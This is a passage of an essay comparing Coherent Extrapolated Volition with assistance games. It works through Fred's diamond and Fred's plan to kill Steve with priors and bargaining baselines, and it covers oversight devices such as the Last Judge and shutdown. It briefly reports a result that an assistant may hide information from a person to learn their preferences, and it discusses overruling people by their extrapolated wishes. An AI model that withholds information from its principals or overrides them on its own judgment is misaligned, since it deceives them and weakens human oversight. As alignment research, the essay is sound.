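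If Sobel and Rosati are right, the programmers' choices include the order of the simulated experiences. Suppose the machine takes a model of Fred through the sympathetic life and then the obtuse one. If the second life dulls his interest in other people, he may recommend obtuseness. With the order reversed, he may recommend sympathy, even though both versions of Fred would have the same information.

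Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations idealisation removes help shape how people value things. For example, someone with unlimited time may no longer see why it matters which friends to spend a short life with.

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a parliament, adapted from a proposal by Bostrom. The machine simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade. No version has to live several lives, so the problems with amnesia disappear, and the voting combines their conflicting advice. The parliament may not avoid the fourth objection, because no member can compare all the lives either, and somebody has to choose the members. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a random selection would produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote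 by the mad".

They also point out that a theory of value has to give the right answer in every case, while an AI using CEV needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* reaches a similar conclusion from its reconstruction of Sobel's argument, which it takes to depend on the premise that the judge must never err. A tolerance for errors helps most if they are small or tend to cancel out. It helps less if everyone's model goes through the same sequence of experiences, because the errors then push everyone's advice in the same direction.

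Yudkowsky answered Sobel in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post. He doubts that a person would always judge a life correctly after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want the machine to count that as a reason to give him any. He would rather have the improved self judge possible futures by his present values, including how much he now cares about his future selves. He grants that this only moves the second objection into the problem of building the improved self. Judging by present values also puts some lives at a disadvantage, such as a life devoted to music for someone not yet interested in it.

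He has a better answer to the fourth objection. People judge gains and losses relative to where they stand, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Experimenters can use this to make people's preferences run in a circle. A machine that needs consistent preferences must therefore convert these judgements into judgements about outcomes anyway. An improved self that judged outcomes rather than gains and losses would no longer see the original person's life as a terrible loss compared with its own.

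*Against utilitarianism* also quotes a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. We charge a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's opinion makes something good for them, it is unclear why the machine should improve the opinion first. The programmers can reply that people want the improvement, as Fred would on finding his box empty. But this reply justifies only the improvements that people want.

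### How far to extrapolate and what to discount

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolated wish can be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability in the result, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want a banana if they get one but will complain if they don't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. He calls all three ad hoc and expects to replace them.

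A machine that extrapolated people's volition only a short distance would keep many present mistakes. Yudkowsky wants to go far enough for people to discover which of their ordinary practices future generations will see the way people today see slavery, but the results get harder to check as the distance grows. He imagines unusually cautious programmers from al-Qaeda who are afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They know that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they want a medium distance, far enough for everyone else to accept Islam. Yudkowsky also wants a medium distance, though he suspects that everybody might end up an atheist. Both he and the programmers would let people's medium-distance selves decide about longer distances.

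The example shows how people can agree on a setting while hoping for opposite results. Arbital describes this as one of the main purposes of CEV and compares it to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. The agreement may be fragile, though, because the al-Qaeda programmers might prefer a shorter distance if they learned that a medium one leads to atheism.

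Yudkowsky would have the machine first find out which of his own desires Fred wants it to consider, and only then work out what kind of AI those desires favour. If it did these in the reverse order, Fred's hatred of Steve could influence the design of the procedure that later determines whether hatred should count.

Wishes to do something should also lose weight faster than wishes to prevent something as extrapolation moves further from people's present selves. Yudkowsky's example is an 80% chance that people's distant selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That chance probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but it doesn't justify filling their lives with cheesecake.

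He gives no formula, but a made-up one shows what the programmers would have to set. Suppose the result is three steps away from people's present wishes, positive wishes and warnings both start at a strength of 0.8, and the machine acts on a score of at least 0.5. If each step halves the strength of a positive wish, the score for promoting cheesecake is $0.8 \times 0.5^3 = 0.1$, and the machine does not promote it. If each step weakens a warning by only a tenth, the score for protecting cheesecake is $0.8 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.58$, and the machine protects it. If the milder discount applied to both, the machine would also promote cheesecake.

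If spread and muddle become too great, the machine should leave the problem for later and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. The programmers also choose how much uncertainty is too much. With a low limit, the machine could shut down when it might have prevented a disaster, while with a high one it could act on wishes that people don't have.

### How much agreement is enough

Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a minor, muddled preference held by 60%, so CEV isn't a simple majority vote. The result can depend on how heavily muddled preferences are discounted. Suppose each group's weight is its size multiplied by the strength and clarity of its preference, with strength 1 for the majority, strength 4 for the minority, and full clarity for the minority. The minority wins by 40 to 30 if muddle halves the majority's weight, but the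 majority wins by 48 to 40 if muddle reduces its weight by only a fifth.

The machine also needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, especially when it would steer people into a narrow range of futures. This rule requires a way to measure how narrow a range is and to distinguish action from prevention. For example, ending old age could count as preventing deaths or as imposing a new condition on everybody. It might need the consent of far fewer people if it counts as prevention.

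Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they didn't belong in the initial dynamic. A rule that requires compromise is hard to remove, because removing it also requires compromise. He wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, but the programmers still have to define "sufficiently strong". He considers it a real possibility that 80% of people would form one bloc and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. A 90% threshold would stop that vote, but it would also stop 85% of people from removing a flaw in the programmers' work.

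Arbital prefers a bargaining model based on Bostrom's parliament, where each group has limited influence and can use most of it on the issue it cares about most. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then prevent it, as long as most people had little to gain from the cruelty. Any such negotiation needs a baseline for what happens if the parties fail to agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, each party then has a random chance of becoming dictator.

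Thomas Cederborg objected that this baseline rewards anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 99% of people would, as dictators, create a world worth 1 to everybody in that majority, while the remaining 1% would create one worth −100 to them. Before the draw, a person in the majority can expect

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

The majority would do better to accept a deal worth 0, in which the hostile 1% use all the world's resources as they like but do no harm. If the hostile group were only 0.5%, the draw would be worth 0.495 to a person in the majority, so the group could still bargain for about half of what the majority would otherwise have had.

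In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than sufficient reason not to use this baseline. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV". The most obvious fix is a baseline in which nothing changes if talks fail. Hostile groups then have no threat to make, but people content with the world as it is have less reason to agree to anything.

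### Renormalisation and its end points

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the programmers to get all these settings right, because renormalisation lets the extrapolated volition replace the initial dynamic, perhaps with something that doesn't extrapolate volition. He compares this to building an AI that is just clever enough to improve its own code. A somewhat faulty initial procedure may still be good enough to find a better one, and the programmers can spend years improving the initial procedure before it rewrites itself.

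This works if the rewriting makes errors smaller. Suppose the programmers have to choose a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for the wishes of people's distant selves, with the rest going to their nearer selves. In each round, the extrapolated people choose the weight for the next. They might follow the rule

$$w' = 0.5w + 0.3,$$

which moves the weight halfway to 0.6 each time. Every start then ends at 0.6, and the programmers' choice affects only the first few rounds.

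Now suppose that whichever selves hold more than half the weight vote themselves more of it, according to the rule

$$w' = 3w^2 - 2w^3.$$

The weights 0, 0.5 and 1 don't change under this rule. Any other starting weight, even one close to 0.5, moves farther from 0.5 each round and converges to 0 if it started below 0.5 or to 1 if it started above.

| Round | First rule, start at 0.45 | First rule, start at 0.55 | Second rule, start at 0.45 | Second rule, start at 0.55 |
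|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both results of the second rule are self-consistent, because at 0 the nearer selves have all the weight and want to keep it, and at 1 the distant selves do. People would approve of the procedure either way, so their approval wouldn't show that the programmers' choice had made no difference. The programmers also can't easily tell in advance which kind of rule people will follow, since the initial dynamic is partly meant to find that out.

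Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting points may lead to different self-consistent results. They may also all lead to nearly the same place, and he doesn't claim to know which. He suggests that a CEV might survey the possible starting points and end points and look for one that clearly stands out, judging them by the opinions humane philosophers would have of them. But the machine would need some procedure to extrapolate those opinions, so the survey could also depend on the starting point. If several end points remain, each best by its own standard, he is content with any of them as long as it is a nice place to live.

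He adds, correctly, that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might also change the distant future. But programmers can foresee some effects of including animals or using a random dictator as a baseline, whereas nobody can predict what the bird will change. He isn't using the comparison to deny responsibility, since he writes in the same passage that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He proposes rolling dice for choices that really are arbitrary, such as the starting numbers for the AI's random processes.

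Some early decisions may also be impossible to undo. Yudkowsky guesses that the procedure's first successor will include a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later version even if people change their minds. He refuses to write one himself because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. But if the first extrapolated generation makes rights permanent, later rounds can't correct a mistake in them that came from the initial dynamic.

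### What the programmers may still do

Because the programmers' choices matter so much, Yudkowsky limits what they may do after making them. They must not tinker with a running CEV, because that would amount to taking over the world. They may refuse to take part, or stop the machine before it starts acting irrevocably.

The programmers might also appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single yes or no. This judgment is difficult because any good future will contain something that shocks people today. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A judge chosen by different standards could reject a future that another would approve, so choosing the judge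 is another way the programmers influence the outcome. Yudkowsky leaves the question of whether the machine needs a Last Judge to further theory.

Programmers who check the result may also be tempted to override it. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks build a CEV and are horrified to see no glorious deaths in combat in its output. If they refuse to look, they avoid the temptation but might miss a fault that turns the world into paperclips. The entry suggests that no information should reach the programmers if the judge says no. For example, the judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

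If an attempt fails, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try again with a different initial dynamic. He allows three tries and calls anyone who needs more incompetent. He equates three tries to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. The limit makes it harder for the programmers to keep trying until they get an answer they especially like. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of producing such an answer, the chance of getting at least one would be 27% with three attempts and 81% with sixteen.

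The figure of 1.6 bits counts only the choice among three finished attempts. Under the second rule for $w$, programmers who start at 0.55 instead of 0.45 get the opposite result, so their choice of starting value supplies one bit in the first attempt alone. They also choose what to attempt next. Yudkowsky's suggestions include extrapolating an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of genetically varied people who are all exceptionally nice. Either would put the programmers' idea of altruism or niceness directly into the starting point.

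Yudkowsky says that if the programmers stop before the machine starts, humanity will be no worse off than before. But in the same essay he expects less careful projects to destroy the world if nobody builds a safe machine first. Stopping could therefore do great harm, which gives a judge who knows this a reason to approve a doubtful result.

Arbital proposes a more elaborate check for the case where most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The machine first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the result but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everybody else if they had the power. The contributors vote once more, and if they still object, the machine shuts down. This check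 gives programmers and funders a veto that nobody else has.

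## The two designs applied to the same cases

Both designs can be applied to two of Yudkowsky's cases. In one, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is in box B. In the other, Fred has decided to kill Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Both designs can refuse to give Fred what he asks for, but the refusals depend on different choices by their builders.

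### Fred and the diamond

Suppose the designers of an assistance game allow two hypotheses: Fred wants the diamond, or he wants box A itself. The right box is worth 1 to him and the wrong one 0. The machine knows that the diamond is in B. A Fred who wants box A always asks for it, while the designers expect a Fred who wants the diamond to guess wrong and ask for A with probability 0.8. If their prior on the diamond is 0.9, then after his request

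$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{asks for A}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.88.$$

| Prior that Fred wants the diamond | Chance that a diamond-seeker asks for A | Posterior | Machine hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | Box B |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 | Box A |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | Box A |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Box A |

With the human model held at 0.8, the machine switches boxes at a prior of about 0.56. Its choice also depends on the stakes. In the second row, it would hand over box B if the diamond were worth 2 to someone who wanted it.

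The last row is the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in 2016. Both players see the whole state of the world, so Fred can't be wrong about where the diamond is. If he wanted the diamond and acted rationally, he would ask for box B, so the machine concludes from his request for box A that he wants that box. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player may see only part of the state. Fred can be wrong in these games, so the designers have to specify what he is likely to believe.

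The machine can also learn about Fred's beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, someone takes a longer route through a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. If they probably thought it was open, their route suggests that they wanted noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route isn't evidence of how much they like noodles. Evans and colleagues gave every unknown quantity a uniform prior between fixed limits, so the 0.8 in Fred's case would become another quantity to learn, and it would need its own prior.

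Yudkowsky lists several other ways to help Fred. The helper could open the boxes and let him look, after which a Fred who wants the diamond would ask for box B, while a Fred who wants box A itself would still ask for A. It could also quietly move the diamond into box A and give him that box, which is worth 1 under both hypotheses, so the prior doesn't matter. The machine has these options only if its designers include them in its list of actions. Yudkowsky also suggests letting Fred make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. The machine would never do this for his benefit, because neither hypothesis gives any value to what he learns.

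Letting Fred look can reveal less about what he wants. If the diamond were in A and he could see it, he would ask for A under both hypotheses. If the machine hid the contents, a diamond-seeker would sometimes ask for B and so reveal his goal. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant may need to hide information to learn a person's preferences when that person picks whatever has the best immediate outcome. The incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or has a way to communicate their preferences.

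CEV reaches box B through the clause "knew more". The machine adds the diamond's location to its model of Fred and works out which box he would then ask for. If Fred loved box A for its own sake, the same procedure would return box A. The programmers therefore don't have to estimate how many people love boxes, if the machine can infer from Fred's mind what he wants. But they have to specify how the machine should separate his beliefs from his desires, so that it changes only the belief.

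In a harder version, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this problem muddled, so the outcome depends on how the programmers treat muddle. In the assistance game, the outcome depends on how the designers interpret Fred's stubbornness. If they think it is twice as likely in someone who wants box A itself as in someone who wants the diamond, the posterior probability that Fred wants the diamond falls from 0.88 to 0.78, and he still gets box B.

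### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky uses the second case to ask whether killing Steve would help Fred, leaving aside whether a decent helper would do it anyway. Suppose the machine serves only Fred, who asks it to help kill Steve. The machine will refuse only if $\Theta$ contains a reward function under which Steve's death is bad for Fred. Suppose the death is worth −10 to a peaceable Fred and 1 to a vengeful one, and refusal is worth 0 to both.

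A machine with a prior of 0.99 that Fred is peaceable will still help him kill Steve after one request if it assumes that people are noisily rational with $\beta = 1$. Under that assumption, a vengeful Fred would ask for help with probability 0.73. A peaceable Fred would ask about once in 22,000 times, because the model makes serious mistakes very rare. One request therefore lowers the probability that Fred is peaceable from 0.99 to 0.006.

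The human model must therefore allow for hatred. If the designers assume that a peaceable Fred would ask in anger with probability 0.2, the posterior is 0.96 and the machine refuses. It would refuse a single request with any prior above about 0.27. But if it treats repeated requests as independent evidence, it helps Fred after the sixth, even with a prior of 0.99. The designers could prevent this by modelling hatred as lasting, so that several requests made in the same rage count for little more than one. They could also leave the vengeful reward function out of $\Theta$, so that no evidence could lead the machine to help. That would be a direct choice of values, and few people would object to it.

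Behaviour can show that someone doesn't want to act on an impulse. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Beth takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop where she knows she would give in. In another, someone visits the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A program that models temptation still gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, while one without such a model infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar routes, and those people also favoured temptation as the explanation.

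Fred might likewise give away his spear before meeting Steve. Suppose a peaceable Fred is ten times as likely to do this as a vengeful one. A machine with a prior of only 0.2 that Fred is peaceable would have helped after one request, but refuses given this evidence.

Fred's hope to be free of hatred is a preference about his own preferences. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, a 2021 paper on modeling changes of preference, observes that many such cases involve two kinds of preference, one of which seems to have priority. In an assistance game, the designers have to decide whether $\theta$ stands for what Fred wants out of hatred, what he would endorse, or some mixture. The game then assumes that Fred knows $\theta$.

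*Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* describes how this assumption can go wrong. A machine asks someone what they really want, and they answer "money" and confirm that they are sure. If the machine assumes that they know their true reward, it sets out to maximise their money. If it assumes that they have only partial, simplified ideas of what they want, it asks how they would feel about having a lot of money but being despised and unable to buy anything. A machine that asked Fred how he would feel about the murder once he no longer hated Steve would do a small part of what CEV does.

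Under CEV, the machine refuses because of the clause "were more the people we wished we were". The clause lets it extrapolate a Fred whose hatred is weaker, and who would regret the plan. Yudkowsky classes this as a medium-distance volition. If the programmers let the machine extrapolate only a short distance, Fred's volition could still include the murder. Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would regard Fred's regret as a short-distance extrapolation, like his regret about the box. The distance the programmers need to allow therefore depends partly on how used people are to modifying their minds.

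The two designs can treat Fred differently if he is proud of his hatred. In an assistance game with a high prior on peaceable people, the AI refuses to help him at first because it wrongly assumes he is peaceable. CEV's extrapolation might strengthen his hatred, so CEV would have to rely on other people's wishes to protect Steve.

### What can correct the starting choices

The main differences are these:

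| | Assistance game | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | Hypothesis space, prior, human model and reward formula | Whose minds count, which changes improve them, how far to extrapolate |
| Source of correction | What people do | What extrapolated people endorse |
| Revision from inside | The belief changes; $\Theta$ and $P_0$ don't | People's extrapolated volition may replace the whole procedure |
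| Easiest thing to inspect | Numbers and formulas | Aims written in ordinary language |
| Evidence from tests | Performance on many small tasks | Predictions of what people would come to want |
| Several people | A welfare function combines their rewards | A rule decides when their wishes agree |

The strongest argument for the assistance game is that Fred can correct it himself by looking in the boxes and asking again, without having to understand the prior. This correction works only if $\Theta$ contains what he wants and his behaviour distinguishes it from the alternatives. In the murder case, following his behaviour is also part of the danger.

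The strongest argument for CEV is that it can correct mistakes that Fred would repeat in everything he does. His present decision still counts for something, and Yudkowsky expects a gradual change to direct voting as people's decisions come to match their volitions. Until then, Fred has to accept that he may be overruled if his future self would predictably be horrified by his decision: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Yudkowsky doesn't think ordinary helpers should reason this way. He writes that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's decision, because people are unreliable at extrapolating each other and too eager to interfere. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions.

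*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games treat facts about how people behave as instructions for how a machine ought to act. It adds that if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that some values are incommensurable, the true utility function the machine is trying to estimate doesn't exist. The paper credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches. CEV can respond to the problem of incommensurable values by finding that people want nothing coherent on some question and not acting on that question. An assistance game lacks this option unless the designers add it, and the machine keeps averaging over reward functions even if none of them describes the person. The objection about turning facts into instructions applies to CEV as well, since it also starts from facts about human minds. Its programmers still have to defend the claim that a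 machine should act on what people would want after a certain kind of reflection.

A critic can easily test a prior in the diamond case by replacing 0.9 with 0.5 and seeing which box the machine hands over. The effects of a prior over thousands of reward functions are harder to foresee. People can debate CEV phrases like "knew more" without any mathematics, which is an advantage, but those phrases don't determine what the code does. Yudkowsky guesses that a running CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He still wants any rules it sets for the world to be understandable.

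Some predictions are testable under both designs. Fred can open box B, and researchers could check how often people who threatened violence later said they were glad that somebody stopped them. More ambitious extrapolations can't be checked this way. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that is 99% confident that 78% to 82% of extrapolated humankind would agree on some proposition, but nobody could survey those extrapolated people to check its estimate.

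### A prior over priors

Revision from inside looks like CEV's clearest advantage. The designers of an assistance game might try to match it by putting a prior over priors. In the diamond case, suppose they give probability $w$ to 0.9 being the right prior and $1-w$ to 0.5. Before Fred does anything, the probability that he wants the diamond is

$$0.9w + 0.5(1-w).$$

With $w = 0.5$ this is 0.7, and the machine treats Fred exactly as it would if the designers had written 0.7. If they add a further prior over $w$, only its mean matters. However many levels they add, the result for one person is a single prior over what he wants.

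The extra level lets a machine that serves many people learn from some of them what to expect of the next. Suppose the machine lets four people look in the boxes, and all four want the diamond. A machine that started with $w = 0.5$ raises its prior for the fifth person from 0.7 to 0.87, and one that started with $w = 0.1$ raises it from 0.54 to 0.72. After a request for box A, the second machine would have given the first person box A, but it now gives the fifth person box B. The designers' choice of $w$ matters less with each person the machine learns about.

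But if only 20% of people wanted the diamond, the prior for the next person would never fall below 0.5, since the designers allowed nothing lower. They would have to widen the list of possible priors, just as they would have to widen $\Theta$ to include a missing goal. The machine would also keep using the same human model and Bayes' rule. Renormalisation can change all of these, or stop the machine from inferring anybody's wishes at all.

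To come closer, the designers could let $\Theta$ include wishes about the machine itself, such as Fred's wish that it ignore what he asks for in anger. They could also let the machine rewrite its inference procedure, which it would do if it expected the new one to serve Fred better. It would judge this by its current beliefs, so it would reject a change that looked worthwhile only under some other prior.

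CEV has a similar weakness, since a faulty initial dynamic might approve a faulty successor. But extrapolated people can object to the procedure for a reason no programmer thought of, if the initial dynamic models them well enough to produce that reason. An assistance game can act on such an objection only if its designers have already allowed for it. A prior over priors therefore makes some starting choices easier to correct with data from other people, but it doesn't give assistance games a full equivalent of renormalisation.

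### When Steve counts too

So far the machine has served only Fred. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people whose rewards differ. Someone must then choose a welfare function to combine those rewards into one for the robot to maximise. It could be the sum of everybody's rewards, or the reward of whoever is worst off.

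Suppose a vengeful Fred gains 1 from Steve's death and Steve loses 10. Under both rules, the machine refuses to help Fred. Now suppose twelve people hate Steve and each gains 1 from his death. The gains and losses now sum to 2, so the machine helps kill him under the first rule but still protects him under the second. Neither result depends on the machine being wrong about what anyone wants.

People may also mislead the robot, because each wants it to serve their own reward rather than the combined one. Fickinger and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid when people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations. In that case, the only deterministic rules that give everybody a best strategy regardless of what others do are those that limit the robot to two courses of action and those that let a single person choose. In a simulated grid world with two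 people, demonstrating honestly was one person's best strategy when the other wanted something similar, but not when the other cared only about a different feature.

CEV doesn't rely on demonstrations, so people can't mislead it by behaving strategically, but the people it extrapolates might still adapt their wishes to the rules of the procedure. In Arbital's version, where the project's contributors vote on the result, the machine removes any concern about that vote from the extrapolated people. The programmers thus decide to exclude one reason people might have for their wishes.

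Arbital uses an example to explain how a machine could help several people at once. Two people ask for juice, and the helper can bring only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, the helper brings that. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to decide whose preference wins, then brings a kind that person likes and the other doesn't mind. A coin toss seems fair for juice but not when Steve's life depends on it, so the machine needs some way to recognise how much is at stake for each person.

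Yudkowsky hopes that hatreds will mostly cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes conflicted, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, added up. Cancellation doesn't help Steve if twelve people hate him and he hates nobody. He might still be safe if some of the twelve wish they didn't hate him, or if strangers care about him. Otherwise he needs a rule that gives extra weight to strong objections, like the one Yudkowsky removed from the initial dynamic.

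*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2017 paper, compares the two approaches more directly. It sets CEV beside three principles from Stuart Russell that resemble the assistance game: a machine should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from people's choices. The paper calls CEV a related notion and warns that neither idea requires everybody to agree on everything. It argues that any analysis must consider the physical resources the machine controls. With enough resources, the helper could bring both kinds of juice and would need no rule for choosing between them, but extra resources would not settle a conflict in which one person wants another dead.

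### Counting influence in bits

Yudkowsky measures three attempts at CEV as 1.6 bits of influence, and the Last Judge's yes or no is one bit. Bits measure how many alternatives someone could choose among, regardless of how much those alternatives differ. The judge's decision on whether an entire future goes ahead therefore counts as one bit, the same as a choice between red and blue paperclips.

Counting the designers' decisions instead of the outcomes can exaggerate their influence. A designer who picks a prior from a million equally spaced values supplies about 20 bits, but in the diamond case the machine still hands over either A or B. Yudkowsky would roll thirteen six-sided dice to set the AI's random starting numbers, which amounts to about 34 bits. A programmer who typed in the numbers instead would supply all 34 bits, but wouldn't control the outcome unless they could predict what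 each number would lead to.

Bits measure how precisely someone can select a result. Programmers who can only accept or reject three finished proposals can't specify the future they want in detail. If the first extrapolation doesn't produce agreement, Yudkowsky would let the machine try different settings itself, but only within a small search. It could vary how far it extrapolates and choose between two orders of evaluation, looking only for coherence and stopping once it finds a satisfactory result. The choice between the two orders takes only one bit, but it could determine how much Fred's hatred counts.

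A more useful measure is how much worse off people could be under one reasonable design than under another. If Fred wants the diamond, the difference between priors of 0.9 and 0.5 is the whole value of the diamond. If he asks for B, there is no difference, because only someone who wants the diamond would ask for B. The difficulty is that this measure needs a standard for "worse off". If two versions of CEV lead to different futures and the people in each prefer their own, the programmers' influence may look small by the standards of either future and very large by the standards of people today.

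### Who should make these choices

Arbital's proposal for sharing control is to agree on the procedure before anybody knows the result. Alice, Bob and Carol can agree now that Dennis and Evelyn should use CEV in an AI they will build later, and set up commitments and checks to make sure they do. As long as nobody has seen what the procedure recommends, Alice has little basis for persuading the others to extrapolate her volition instead of Bob's. This would give people outside the project some say over the general design, but Dennis and Evelyn would still choose many of the settings unless the agreement covered those too.

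In Fickinger and colleagues' design, several people share control of the robot while it is learning. The robot repeatedly picks one of them to operate it and learns from what that person does. Operating the robot also earns the person a reward, so misleading it means giving up something they want, which makes honesty more attractive. The designers still choose the welfare function that the robot will maximise afterwards.

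A public body could also choose a prior, but it would need a rule for combining opinions. Suppose 60% of its members favour a prior of 0.5 in the diamond case and 40% favour 0.9. Fred gets box A if the body takes a majority vote, which sets the prior at 0.5, but box B if it averages the opinions, which sets it at 0.66. Since this prior is partly a forecast, the members would do better to find out how many people want diamonds before they vote. It would be harder to settle with evidence whether the machine should add up rewards or protect whoever is worst off, so that choice is better suited to a public decision.

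In 2004 Yudkowsky worried more about premature argument than about a lack of public involvement. Anyone who wanted to argue on his mailing list about what CEV would produce first had to donate to the Singularity Institute: $10 to argue for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 permanently. Pointing out problems and discussing the technical side remained free. He thought arguments about outcomes were fun and distracted people from the design. But it is hard to discuss the design without discussing outcomes, because people who don't know what a setting might do to Fred or Steve have little basis for choosing it.
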